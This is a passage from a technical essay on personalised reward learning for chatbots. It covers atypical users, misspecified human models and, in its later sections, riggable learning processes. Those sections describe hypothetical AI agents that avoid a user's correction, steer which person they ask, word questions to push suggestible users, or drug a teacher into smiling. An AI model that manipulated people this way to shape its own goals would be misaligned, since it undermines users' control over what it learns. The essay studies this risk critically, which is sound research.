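where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons from each, W is how much the error varies within one person's choices, and B is how much it varies between people. More comparisons per person shrink W/n but leave B alone. Only more people can reduce that part.

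When a type makes up 5% of the population, the first difficulty is getting any of its members into the sample. A random panel of 20 raters has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a panel of five has a 77% chance. If the type makes up 1% of the population, even a panel of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. Based on the bound alone, a developer with a fixed number of comparisons should collect one each from as many people as possible. But VPL needs several comparisons from the same person to learn how people's choices are related, so the developer has to balance the number of people against the number of comparisons per person.

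### How well personalisation works

Researchers have little real data to test any of this on. On Pick-a-Pic, a large set of human choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues beat the best existing model even with a single prototype. They attribute this to strict instructions, which raters apply instead of their own taste.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population of users. It collects 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each and scores every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user scores answers by a weighted average of the ten models' scores. These users often disagreed, and a single answer won a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead asked a model to judge answers as people of various backgrounds might, one answer won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts. Because every simulated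 user is a mix of the same ten models, this population can't show how a method that assumes users are mixes of known preferences would handle someone who isn't.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far. It compares eight methods on three datasets, using the same small language model, LLaMA-2-7B. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. On Reddit TL;DR, nearly all the methods performed about equally well because there was little to personalise. The five most active raters in that dataset each sided with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs.

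Training one reward model for everybody, with a learned description of each user, gave the best average accuracy. It beat separate models for each user by up to 6%, but the separate models did better for rare users. One of eight simulated users based on *PersonalLLM* agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, the method with the best average captured them only partly, and a single shared model without these descriptions failed to capture them. A good average can therefore hide a poor result for one user in eight, and could do the same for 50 users in 1,000.

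Dong and colleagues also tested new users who had supplied between 30 and 300 comparisons, though even 30 is a lot to ask of an ordinary user. Finding the most similar known user and borrowing that user's reward model worked only slightly better than using the shared model. A method trained across many users to predict choices from a few examples was nearly as accurate as a separate model trained on a user's full data. So other people's data helps with a new user, but a system has to do more with it than find the most similar person.

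Personalisation also made the reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning, an effect Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that developers had already trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's choices, and ran it on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores safe and correct answers above bad ones. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. The decline appeared on the two datasets with simulated users but not on Reddit TL;DR, the only one with human raters, where personalisation had changed little. RewardBench also measures the reward model's judgment, not the behaviour of a finished chatbot. Still, the decline appeared with the method that trains a separate model for each user, which had worked best for the rare user.

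There is less evidence for clustering. Shashidhar and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of 21 Reddit TL;DR raters, using a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. A single model for all raters picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test pairs. When the raters were split into two clusters, each with its own model, the models scored 53.2% and 52.7%. Shashidhar and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and give no margins of error. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Raters in this dataset mostly agree, so the models had probably learned little even about shared preferences.

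The clusters may not be stable either. Shashidhar and colleagues represented each rater by a list of numbers and compared the lists. The most similar pair they report had a similarity of 0.80 with eight numbers per rater, but with 16 numbers it was a different pair, with a similarity of 0.45. A user near the edge of a cluster could move to another if a developer changed a setting unrelated to her, such as the length of the lists.

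### Accurate rewards that training can't reach

A system might identify a user's type correctly, learn her reward function accurately, and still fail to serve her. Kim and Choi (2026) studied this in *To Go Far, Go Together* with two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. Each scripted user wanted a certain style of movement, such as a particular speed, and some also cared about energy use or height. Every user's reward model predicted at least 90% of her choices on new pairs.

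Training a separate policy for each user from the same starting point worked for some targets and failed for others. For a cheetah user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 was still only 0.001 after eight times the initial amount of training. Training improves a policy by trying small variations and keeping those that earn more reward, so a robot that can barely move never gets close enough to that speed to learn which variations lead towards it.

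Kim and Choi therefore used some users' policies as starting points for others. Their method trains a policy for one user and checks how well it would suit everybody else. It then trains for a user who is still poorly served but whom an existing policy suits reasonably well. For example, a policy for a slow runner can lead to one for a medium-speed runner, and then to one for a fast runner. With populations of 12 and 100 users, average satisfaction was between 1.2 and 2.1 times that of the best competing method. Training for the 100 users took 1.6 hours, compared with 22 hours when each policy was trained separately. Satisfaction fell sharply when they randomised the order for the hardest targets.

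Kim and Choi drew the preferred speeds evenly from a range, so the poorly served users in this experiment weren't rare. Their preferred speeds were far from where training began. But the method depends on having users in between, so an atypical user whose wishes are both distant and isolated would have no such chain of policies leading to her. Nobody has yet shown how much of this carries over to language models, which start out able to produce most kinds of answer.

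### Gray sheep

The same problem arose decades ago in recommender systems, which suggest films or articles. Many of them use collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. At the 1999 ACM SIGIR conference on information retrieval, Claypool, Gokhale and colleagues presented an online newspaper recommender that combined collaborative filtering with filtering by content. The term "gray sheep", for users whom collaborative filtering serves badly, comes from that work.

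*Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022), a literature review, defines gray sheep as users who don't consistently agree or disagree with any reference group. A system could use consistent disagreement by recommending whatever the group dislikes. But a gray sheep agrees with one group about some films and with another about others, with no usable pattern.

Others use the term more loosely. *The Relationship between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration* (2019) measures a user's inconsistency as the average distance between her ratings and everyone's average rating of the same items. Someone who gives three films 5, 1 and 4 stars when their averages are 2, 4 and 4 has an inconsistency of (3 + 3 + 0) / 3, or 2. This score doesn't separate users with unique tastes from members of a small group. Our 50 atypical users would all score high if they wanted the same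 brief answers, yet a system could learn about each from the other 49. With enough data, it could serve them as a type of their own, which it couldn't do for a true gray sheep because no group shares her tastes.

Recommendation quality can differ greatly between users. *Eigenvalue analogy for confidence estimation in item-based recommender systems* (2018) ranked 70,000 users by a number that reflects how well a user's ratings fit the item similarities the system has learned. Recommendations for users with high values scored almost ten times as high as those for users with low values on a standard measure of how near the top of the list the right items appear. For users with very low values, quality fell to about zero with both algorithms tested. A longer rating history did not guarantee good recommendations, since quality ranged from very poor to average among users with 50 ratings each.

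Matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering, predicts a rating by multiplying learned features of an item by a user's weights and adding the results. Barreto and colleagues' reward features use the same arithmetic. Gras, Brun and Boyer note in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations* that such systems are accurate on average but consistently fail on some users, and that earlier research had traced these failures to people who only partly agree with others. This is a reason to expect similar failures in personalised chatbots, although a reward model gets more information from an answer's text than a recommender gets from a film's ratings.

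Recommender researchers have had some success in finding these users, whom they call gray sheep. Zheng (2025), in *Using Outlier Detection to Identify Grey-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems*, compared 12 outlier detection methods on two sets of film ratings. The methods identified more gray sheep from users' learned weights than from their similarity to other users. Once a system has found such a user, it can stop relying on other people's ratings. *Fulfilling the needs of gray-sheep users in recommender systems, a clustering solution* describes a method that separates gray sheep from the other clusters and recommends films with content similar to what each of them liked before. A chatbot could likewise fit a separate reward function to an isolated user if she had given enough feedback.

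## Users whose behaviour fits none of the system's models

An assistant can treat a user who fits none of its models differently only if its method detects the mismatch. Bayes' rule compares the types on the developer's list with each other, but it doesn't check whether any of them fits her. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside the possibilities it allows for. When that happens, more data can make a system more certain without making it more accurate.

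### Certainty by coin toss

Suppose the system models two types of user. Type A picks the detailed answer over the brief one 90% of the time, and type B picks it 10% of the time. A new user wants detailed answers about her work and brief ones about everything else. Her questions are a random, even mix of the two, so she picks the detailed answer half the time. The system ignores the subject of the question.

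Each detailed pick multiplies the odds of type A by 9, and each brief pick divides them by 9, so only the gap between the two counts matters. After 100 choices, chance typically produces a gap of about 10 (the standard deviation is the square root of 100), such as 55 picks of one kind and 45 of the other. Then

log odds = 10 × ln 9 ≈ 22

or about 3.5 billion to 1. If 55 of her picks were detailed, the system is almost certain that she is type A. If 45 were, it is just as certain that she is type B.

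Much smaller gaps have nearly the same effect. A gap of 4 gives odds of 6,561 to 1, and 76% of users like her would have a gap at least that large. The prior also has little effect. If the system starts with odds of 19 to 1 on type A, a lead of two brief picks outweighs them, and after 100 choices the system would still favour type B for 46% of such users.

With the same penalty as before (β = 0.25), the policy for either type gives that type's preferred style more than 99.9% of the time. Two people with identical wishes and identical habits can therefore end up with assistants with opposite styles. This is the clearest case of an unpredictable learned policy, because a developer who knew the user's wishes, the prior and the algorithm still couldn't say which assistant the user would get. When pooling overrode a minority, anyone who knew the population could have calculated the result.

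Huggins and Miller (2020) proved in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* that, on a large dataset, when two models fit the truth equally badly, Bayes' rule is equally likely to give nearly all the probability to either one, rather than splitting it evenly. As more data arrive, the probability can swing between the two models indefinitely. A user who has had brief answers for months could suddenly start getting long ones, even though nothing about her has changed.

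Few real users are exactly halfway between two types, but being close to halfway causes similar problems for a long time. Someone who picks the detailed answer 52% of the time is slightly closer to type A. Starting from even odds, the system rates type B as more likely for 31% of such users after 100 choices and for 10% after 1,000, usually with great confidence. After 10,000 choices it almost always settles on type A, but that model predicts that the user will pick the detailed answer 90% of the time instead of 52%.

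The user's record shows that neither type fits. Someone of type A would make 55 or fewer detailed picks in 100 less than once in a billion billion attempts, and 55 detailed picks are even less likely from type B. But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the result is the same however small both are. Unless the developer adds a separate check of how well the best type fits, the poor fit won't lower the system's confidence.

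A longer list of types would help. Suppose it included a type that picks each style half the time. Even with a prior of one in a million, that type would be more than 100 billion times as probable as type A after a record of 55 to 45. A system that could fit any difference in reward between the styles would likewise estimate a difference near zero. Both systems would predict the overall share of her picks well, but they would describe her as indifferent to length, when she has firm views that depend on the subject. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models of human feedback need to be personal, contextual and dynamic, and a model of this user needs to be contextual to capture how her preference changes with the subject.

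### Odd values or odd reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether unusual clicks come from unusual wishes or unusual reasoning. Their one-line proof defines a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is, so any reward function is consistent with that behaviour.

They also describe three "degenerate" accounts, which fit every person perfectly and are useless as descriptions of what anyone wants. Applied to the user above, they are:

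- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her clicks regardless.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it perfectly.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst option.

On the second account, the user can't make a mistake, because even if she approves a worse answer because it flatters her, approving it was exactly what she wanted.

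Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these degenerate accounts either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's behaviour in one short step, so a pair that fits the behaviour can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. A few lines of code turn that description into any of the degenerate accounts, so they are close to the minimum length.

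If every reward function remains possible, then whatever policy the system follows, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the greatest loss any policy could cause.

The argument is weaker where it claims that a sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, because Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for this but no proof. A sensible account would have to specify the size of every bias, including how much more irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to take sides where cultures, or even one person's own judgements, disagree about what is irrational. But a sensible account could be long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, if the behaviour actually comes from wishes and reasoning. That objection doesn't rule out the reversed account, in which the user wants the opposite of what the sensible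 account says and reliably chooses against her own wishes, because reversing both signs adds only one line of code.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. With a few such assumptions and enough data, a system might infer the rest. Two modest assumptions exclude the three degenerate accounts. The first is that people lean towards the better option and choose at random between equally good ones. The second is that they care about the answers and not about the act of picking. Most reward learning relies on both. For atypical users, it matters how badly these assumptions can fail before the system learns something false.

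### The rationality coefficient

The Bradley–Terry model has a more general form, with a number b that measures how reliably people choose what they prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

This number, b, is the rationality coefficient. At b = 0 every choice is random, and at very high values people never make mistakes. The formula used so far sets b to 1, which *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes as a common default.

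Suppose a user prefers detailed answers by 1 but always chooses in a hurry, so her true coefficient is 0.2. She picks the brief answer 45% of the time, and in ten comparisons she has a 26% chance of picking it six or more times. Suppose she picks it exactly six times, and the system must decide whether she prefers detail by 1 or brevity by 1. Each pick shifts the odds by a factor of e^b, where b is the coefficient the system assumes, and she has made two more brief picks than detailed ones. If the system assumes a coefficient of 5, the odds are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong conclusion that she prefers brevity. With the correct coefficient, they would be 1.5 to 1, and the system would still be open to correction.

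The coin-toss example has the same structure. Types A and B are equivalent to people who prefer one style by 1 and have a coefficient of 2.2, so they are far more consistent than the real user.

Ghosal and colleagues proved that the probability the model gives to a person's mistaken choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. Underestimating the coefficient is safer. If a person never errs, her true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones however low the assumed coefficient is, although a lower coefficient makes the system learn more slowly. Starting from even odds, the system needs a lead of 15 picks to become 95% sure with a coefficient of 0.2, but only one pick with a coefficient of 5. A developer who sets a single coefficient for all 1,000 users therefore has to choose between a system that learns slowly about the 950 typical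 users and one that draws premature conclusions about the few hurried ones.

Fitting a coefficient, b, to each person requires extra information, because comparisons can only be used to estimate b multiplied by the difference in reward. Ghosal and colleagues got this information by giving people a known goal and measuring how well they pursued it. In a study where seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls, this calibration improved what the system learned from their demonstrations. It made little difference to what the system learned from their comparisons, which were nearly free of mistakes. Asking chatbot users to rate answers as though they wanted something else would be harder, and the researchers acknowledge that calibration won't always be practical.

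A fitted coefficient can also compensate for some systematic biases. In simulations, it helped with short-sighted people, who give too little weight to later rewards, but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best coefficient for an optimist varied with what she wanted, so a value measured on one goal didn't work for another. When the optimism was strong, no reward function fitted well at any coefficient.

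*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared the harm from biases with the harm from not knowing about them. In simulated decision problems, including a driving task, a system that knew a person's bias learned about as well from some biased people as from others. A system that wrongly assumed ordinary noisy choice did far worse. In one case, a simulated person who could look only four steps ahead walked to a small nearby reward because the larger one was out of view. A system that assumed she could see both would conclude that the nearby reward was worth almost as much to her as the larger one.

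### Options she never had and facts she got wrong

A person's choice is evidence of what they prefer only relative to the alternatives they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

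Simulated people demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. In each case, the system had a mistaken list of the routes the person could have shown. The table gives the system's regret for three kinds of mistake. Regret is the reward it lost compared with a system that had the correct list.

| Was the best route open to the person? | Did the person have routes that the system's list lacked? | Mean regret | Largest regret |
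|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| No | No | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Yes | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases in which the system learned the opposite of the truth. A chatbot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a glitch hides three plainly written answers from a user and shows her only two, both full of jargon. One is an old draft that is missing from the log. She picks the other because it has slightly less jargon. In the log, she appears to have passed over three plain answers for the most technical one.

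Freedman and colleagues also found that mistakes about the list of options can cancel out. If a person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is equally likely to be the true one, the expected regret is zero. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who looks at averages over many random errors, but less so for a user whose screen reader hides the same options every day, because the errors in her case are all in the same direction.

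People can also know all their options but misjudge the consequences. A user might pick brief answers because she wrongly believes detailed ones use up her monthly allowance. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested the effect of such beliefs in a randomised trial with 211 people. They taught participants how movement worked in a grid navigation task, then used written instructions to change that understanding. The participants' feedback changed with their beliefs, whether they were comparing routes, correcting a route or switching the system off. Standard methods assume the person and the system agree about how the world works, so they would record the misunderstanding as a preference.

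### How much a wrong model matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves an alarming result and a reassuring one on this question.

Hong and colleagues prove a theorem about tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a person could exist whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward function the system infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person would also have been more likely to take each recorded action than any other. They construct such a person by starting from the model's predictions and changing the behaviour only at the exact actions in the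 record. They consider this too contrived to be likely in practice.

The reassuring theorem gives a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the model

The model's error is how far its predicted choice probabilities are from the person's real ones in the situations she meets. c reflects how clearly the best-fitting reward fits the data better than nearby rewards do. If c is above zero, halving the model's error halves the limit. Roughly, c is above zero only if, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. This condition holds for many ordinary biases, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

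Their experiments supported the reassuring theorem. In one, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers built a model that imitated their play, then changed the system's assumed model of the player in steps, from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. As the assumed model got closer to the imitation, the system's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved, with no sudden failures. But the system had to infer only one number, and the imitation combined all ten players, so the test gives little evidence about a player unlike the other nine.

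Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The disagreement is partly about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define the two reward functions. By that measure, a function that gives detail 0.01 more reward than brevity is very close to one that gives brevity 0.01 more than detail, yet a system that maximises the first always gives detailed answers and a system that maximises the second never does. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also object that Hong and colleagues' theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide, and that nobody has established how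 often its condition on c holds.

Even if the condition holds, the theorem guarantees little for atypical users. It limits the error in the reward to a multiple of the error in the model, and the model is most wrong about these users. Improving the model for the 950 typical users would reduce its average error across the population but might not reduce its error for the other 50.

### Users who are still learning

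Some users fit no fixed type because they are still learning what they like. A new user might try detailed answers for a few weeks before settling on brief ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from watching such a person without seeing how much she enjoyed each choice.

One approach first assumes only that the user improves, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is the best one. If each choice can lose at most 1, the observer's total loss exceeds hers by no more than 1. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of her whole reward function, however long the observer watches. For example, once she has settled on brief answers, she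 may give no further sign of whether she prefers a table or a long paragraph.

The observer can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes. Suppose her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, but her choices remain noisy as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with a known rationality coefficient. She still sometimes picks lesser options, and picks the better ones among them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the rewards of all the options from how often she chooses each, once it fixes the sum of the rewards. Whether an observer can also learn to match her choice probabilities efficiently remains a conjecture.

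Both results concern an observer that only watches the user. An assistant also chooses which answers a new user sees, and she can't find out that she likes a style if the assistant never shows it to her.

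## When the system's own actions decide what it learns

An assistant that learns during use can choose what to ask a user and how to word it. If it can predict how her reply would change its goals, it may have a reason to steer her towards one reply. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) traced this problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which can motivate a system to manipulate the process that supplies its values.

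An article on Arbital, an online collection of explanations, describes a delivery robot with this problem. The robot assigns a 60% probability to a customer wanting her parcel at home and 40% to her wanting it at her office. It acts on the more likely possibility, so its current reward function gives 1 for delivery to her home and 0 for delivery to her office. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and if she sees the robot going the wrong way, she will correct it. Under this reward function, that route is worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that she will send the robot to her office. A detour that avoids her is worth 1 minus a penalty for the extra distance, so the robot will take even a fairly long one.

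A robot that kept both possibilities in its calculation would instead meet the customer, because that guarantees the right delivery, which is worth 1, while avoiding her is worth 0.6. But this works only if her reply reveals a wish she already had. If the robot's design makes whatever she says correct by definition, the robot may do better by influencing what she says. Armstrong and colleagues made this distinction precise in their 2020 paper on learning rewards online.

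### Histories, environments and learning processes

In their framework, a system takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The record of actions and observations is called a history. A policy gives the probability of each action after a given history, and an environment gives the probability of each observation. The system doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule.

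A learning process is the rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions. This definition is deliberately broad. It covers asking a user what she wants, and it also covers writing a goal on a piece of paper and reading it back. The system chooses the policy with the highest value, where

value = Σ P(history | policy, prior) × Σ P(reward function | history) × reward of that history

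The first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. The system therefore scores each history with the reward function it will have learned by the end of that history. An action can raise the value by improving the outcome or by changing the reward function used to score it.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The child stands for the system. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 after learning the banker reward function and 1 after learning the doctor one. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of the mother's and father's answers.

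Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that they are equally likely to favour either career. Asking either parent then tells the child which kind of family it lives in. This learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends only on facts about the world and not on the system's actions. Formally, there must be a fixed rule that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every history

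P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

where the sum runs over environments. In this family the rule is simply that the parents' shared answer is correct.

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". It can choose its own career by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother is worth 10 while asking the father is worth 1. This process is riggable, because the system can push its expected result in a chosen direction. A process is unriggable if, from every point in the interaction onwards, the average

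Σ P(history | policy, prior) × (average reward function learned from that history)

is the same for every policy. Here it is the banker reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor one if the child asks the father.

An intermediate case is a family in which all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask, and the process is unriggable. But the process isn't uninfluenceable. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is right, while asking the father would make it certain that medicine is right. This environment remains possible after either answer, so a fixed rule would have to make both careers the correct one in it. No rule can do that, so the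 correct career isn't determined until the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that an honest investigator can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. Looking at the coin makes an observer certain of heads or of tails, but the expected probability of heads stays at one half. Someone who is allowed to turn the coin over before reading it can make that probability whatever they like.

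### A pointless question, a refusal to ask and the wrong parent

Armstrong and colleagues built the example as a small grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much total reward each action leads to. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats the two reward functions as equally likely. The first parent it reaches determines which one it takes as correct.

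The researchers took the mother's answer as correct. They compared each agent with a counterfactual version whose reward function was whatever the mother would have said if asked.

| What the agent knew in advance | What it learned to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
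| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, but on an unknown answer | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent could already predict exactly what the mother would say. It still spent four turns walking to her and back, because its learning process counted only answers it had received.

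The agent in the second row could predict that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, which would leave it with at most a small reward. By not asking, it kept the probability of the banker reward function at 50%, so its expected reward was 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the single move north). By the mother's standard, what it collected was worth nothing, so its total was -0.1 after the move.

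The third agent did ask, but it asked the father. When the parents disagreed, which happened half the time, its reward was −0.3 by the mother's standard. Its learning process was unriggable, so it wasn't favouring either career. It chose the father only because he was nearer.

### Losing reward for certain

The agent that asked a pointless question would have gained 0.4 by going straight to the money, whichever reward function was correct. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that another policy would do better under every reward function the system might learn. A simpler example is the earlier one of the child whose mother always says "banker" and whose father always says "doctor", now with a penalty of 1 for asking the mother.

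| | Under the banker reward function | Under the doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask the mother** | 9 | 0 |
| **Ask the father** | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But asking the mother selects the first column and asking the father selects the second, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows its best policy. They also prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others but keeps the rule by which histories select them. So a riggable system does not necessarily sacrifice reward under its original reward functions. For example, the child in the table would lose nothing under either reward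 function if there were no penalty for asking the mother.

The relabelling matters because users' comparisons don't determine which constant the developer should add to each reward function. Suppose a developer adds 20 to every outcome under the doctor reward function. A child who already knew that medicine was right would behave as before, since all its options have risen equally. But a child who can choose its reward function now compares 10 with 21 and asks the father. In an unriggable process the same change would have no effect, because the chance of ending up with the doctor reward function is the same whatever the system does. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* suggests choosing constants that make the competing reward functions about equally easy to satisfy, which would remove the pressure towards one of them. That requires the developer to recognise which reward functions are competing,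 and the post gives reasons to doubt that this is always possible.

Another suggestion came from a reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post on the same problem. The system could choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update only afterwards. Under this rule, the delivery robot still avoids the customer if it foresees that its estimate may change. If it ignores future changes, it won't make the detour, but it also won't seek her out when it is unsure.

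An unriggable learning process isn't always sensible. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it normally gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it then gets its reward when the opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

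A further theorem states that every unriggable process has the same expected result as some uninfluenceable one, if the list of possible environments is long enough. This doesn't guarantee that the system is learning about something real, because the matching uninfluenceable process can be very odd. For the family in which all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, it assigns one and a half times the banker reward function minus half the doctor one when both parents say "banker", and an equal mix when they disagree. These rewards average out correctly after any single answer, and the agent behaves exactly as before and still asks whichever parent is nearer.

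An uninfluenceable learning process stops an agent from rigging what it learns, but the agent may still have an incentive to manipulate its teacher. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an agent whose fixed reward function counts its teacher's smiles. The agent has nothing left to learn about its reward, so it has nothing to rig, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that makes people smile.

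### When one family in twenty disagrees

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss rare types, but their definitions determine what happens when one appears. Take 1,000 families. In 475 of them both parents say "banker", and in another 475 both say "doctor". If these were the only families, the process would be uninfluenceable and asking either parent would be worth 5.5. In the remaining 50, or 5%, the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". Then

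asking the mother = 0.525 × 10 + 0.475 × 1 = 5.725

asking the father = 0.475 × 10 + 0.525 × 1 = 5.275

The process is now riggable, and the system will give up as much as 0.45 in reward to ask the mother. It has to choose whom to ask before it knows what kind of family it is dealing with, so it gives up the reward in every family. If asking the mother yields 0.4 less reward than asking the father, the system still asks her. In 950 families she gives the same answer the father would have given, so the system loses 0.4 for nothing. In the other 50, asking her changes the answer from "doctor" to "banker". Asking the father would have been better by 0.4 under both reward functions, so a 5% minority is enough to make the system sacrifice reward with certainty.

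Which parent the system prefers to ask depends on how the 50 families disagree. If their mothers said "doctor" and their fathers "banker", the system would accept a penalty of up to 0.45 to ask the father. If they were split evenly between the two patterns, asking either parent would be worth 5.5, and the system would ask whichever was easier to reach. A tester who knew only that 5% of families disagree couldn't predict which parent the system would ask.

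A small change in the share of such families can also change which parent the system asks. In the grid, reaching the mother and returning takes two more turns than reaching the father, which adds a penalty of 0.2. Each percentage point of families with a banker mother and a doctor father adds 0.09 to the advantage of asking the mother. The system therefore asks the father in every family if 2% of families are of this kind, and the mother in every family if 3% are.

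A chatbot that asks users about their preferences could face the same choice. Suppose that, however it words the question, 475 users will ask for brief answers and another 475 will ask for detailed ones, while 50 will agree to whatever it suggests. Asking "Shall I keep this short?" is then like asking the mother, and asking "Shall I go into detail?" is like asking the father. If brief answers are easier to do well, a system that treats each reply as final has an incentive to ask everyone the first question.

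Identifying the suggestible users would reduce the waste but increase the pressure on them. The choice of wording gains the system nothing with a user who would give the same reply to either question, but with one of the 50 it gains the full difference between 10 and 1. The system would therefore accept a loss of up to 9 to use the wording that gets the reply it can satisfy more easily.

### The case against a motive to rig

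In the parent example, the answer given makes a career correct. Some researchers argue that nobody would build a value-learning system this way. Their alternative is an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and an AI system share a reward function that only the person knows. The system has to infer it from what the person does.

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that such a system would still have an incentive to manipulate people into confirming a reward function that is easy to maximise. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that developers normally treat a person's preferences as settled before the system first acts, so what she says is only evidence of them. If the system understands that its pressure produced her statement, it won't treat the statement as good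 evidence, and if it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to apply the pressure. Christiano said he couldn't construct a Bayesian agent that would manipulate people as Armstrong described.

Jessica Taylor, another commenter, illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose a system assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The system assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have just taken the drug. Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The system expects to learn just as much by asking her without giving her the drug, so it doesn't give her any.

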